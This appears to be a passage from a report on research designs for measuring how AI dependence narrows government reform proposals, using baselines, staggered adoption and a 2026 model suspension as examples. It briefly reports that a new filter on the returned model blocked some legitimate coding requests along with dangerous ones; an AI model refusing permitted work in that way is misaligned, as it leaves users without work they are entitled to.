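If every country depends on AI, the most obvious remaining baseline is a government's own record from before it adopted AI, including any lists of options it wrote then. This comparison does not remove the year effect, so the researcher still needs some reason to think that politics would otherwise have stayed the same. The records must also begin before the government adopted AI. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) explains that without data from before the treatment began, the usual calculation gives only the change in the effect. If AI had already removed six reforms when the records began and had removed ten by the end, the calculation would give −4 rather than −10.

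The starting date may be earlier than a ministry's contract suggests, since officials may have asked a chatbot for ideas years before the ministry bought one. Spiro treated November 2022 as a boundary because anyone could consult ChatGPT after that.

**Staggered adoption** helps while some countries have adopted AI and others have not. It becomes misleading if early adopters serve as the baseline for later ones. Suppose country A adopts in 2027 and then loses two more reforms every year. B adopts in 2030 and loses two that year. Comparing B's change in 2030 with A's gives −2 − (−2) = 0, although AI has reduced the number of reforms in both countries. Comparing B with a country that has not yet adopted gives the right answer, −2, but eventually there will be no such country. Governments that adopt first may also be unusual, for example because they like changing how the state works.

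A jurisdiction could deliberately hold back from using AI to serve as a baseline. A country that refuses AI because it distrusts the technology is a poor baseline, because the same distrust may lead it to propose more rules. A federal state could create a better one by choosing provinces at random. If it had 20 provinces that set their own social policy, it might pick five to keep using clerks to pay benefits for ten years. Residents of those five might wait longer for payments and reasonably ask why. Their ministers would also read the same news as ministers elsewhere and might use the same chatbots, so the baseline would still be imperfect.

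Comparing domains within a country, such as pensions and building safety, removes the effect of national politics but fails when both domains use the same AI tool. If officials in both departments use the same assistant, and it keeps ten pension reforms and four building safety reforms from being proposed, the comparison shows a loss of only six. The method stops working once every domain depends on AI.

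Even when every country depends on the same systems, a supplier's service may fail unexpectedly, and the researcher can then see how long each state took to replace it and whether ministers became more cautious. Suppose a government thought there was a 5 per cent chance that offending its supplier would interrupt its pension system, and raised that estimate to 20 per cent after a suspension elsewhere. If an interruption would cost 40 million a week for 30 weeks, the expected cost of offending the supplier would rise from 60 million to 240 million. The government would then drop its plans for a rule worth 100 million to it, though nothing else had changed.

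The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 illustrates the difficulties. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the United States applied export controls on 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. This ruled out what might have been an ideal comparison between Americans, who would have kept the model, and everyone else.

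Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reported the model's worldwide return the next day. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days before the suspension, so few ministries could have come to rely on it, and they could use other models while it was unavailable. A break of less than three weeks is unlikely to affect a legislative programme. News of the suspension also reached every government at once, so the year effect would absorb much of any new caution.

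The service was also not quite the same when it came back. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a new filter that blocked some legitimate coding requests along with dangerous ones. The testing group BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently verified this. A ministry that grew more cautious in July might have been reacting to the suspension or to a less useful tool.

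Planned retirements of old models are easier to study but less like a shock, since companies usually announce them in advance and customers prepare. They are better for testing how advice changes between models, because a ministry could ask the old model and its successor the same questions before the old one is withdrawn and see which options the new one adds or drops.

### What must be ready before dependence is general

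Some of these substitutes are only available to researchers who prepare early.

| Substitute | What governments must do | Latest useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier records | Preserve old drafts and costings, and ask officials when they first used AI tools | Before files disappear and memories fade |
| Staggered adoption | Record each adoption date and measure dependence every year | Before the last countries adopt |
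| Holding back | Draw the provinces by lot and fund their clerks for the whole period | While the clerks still work there |
| Domains within a country | Write the lists of options and choose the domains | Before the first domain adopts |
| Interruptions | Keep a running record of options and of which system each department uses | Before the next interruption |

Governments can start recording service interruptions late and still learn something, because services will keep failing. They can also reconstruct some adoption dates from contracts. Most Treasury papers from 2022 will stay closed until the early 2040s under Britain's twenty-year rule, but they already exist, and archivists only have to keep them.

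Holding some jurisdictions back from adopting the AI systems is the hardest option to postpone. A federal government that decided in 2040 to return five provinces to manual pension administration would first have to hire and train clerks. By then, the officials drafting those provinces' reforms might have used AI tools for their whole careers, so taking the tools away would not show what they would have proposed had they never used them.
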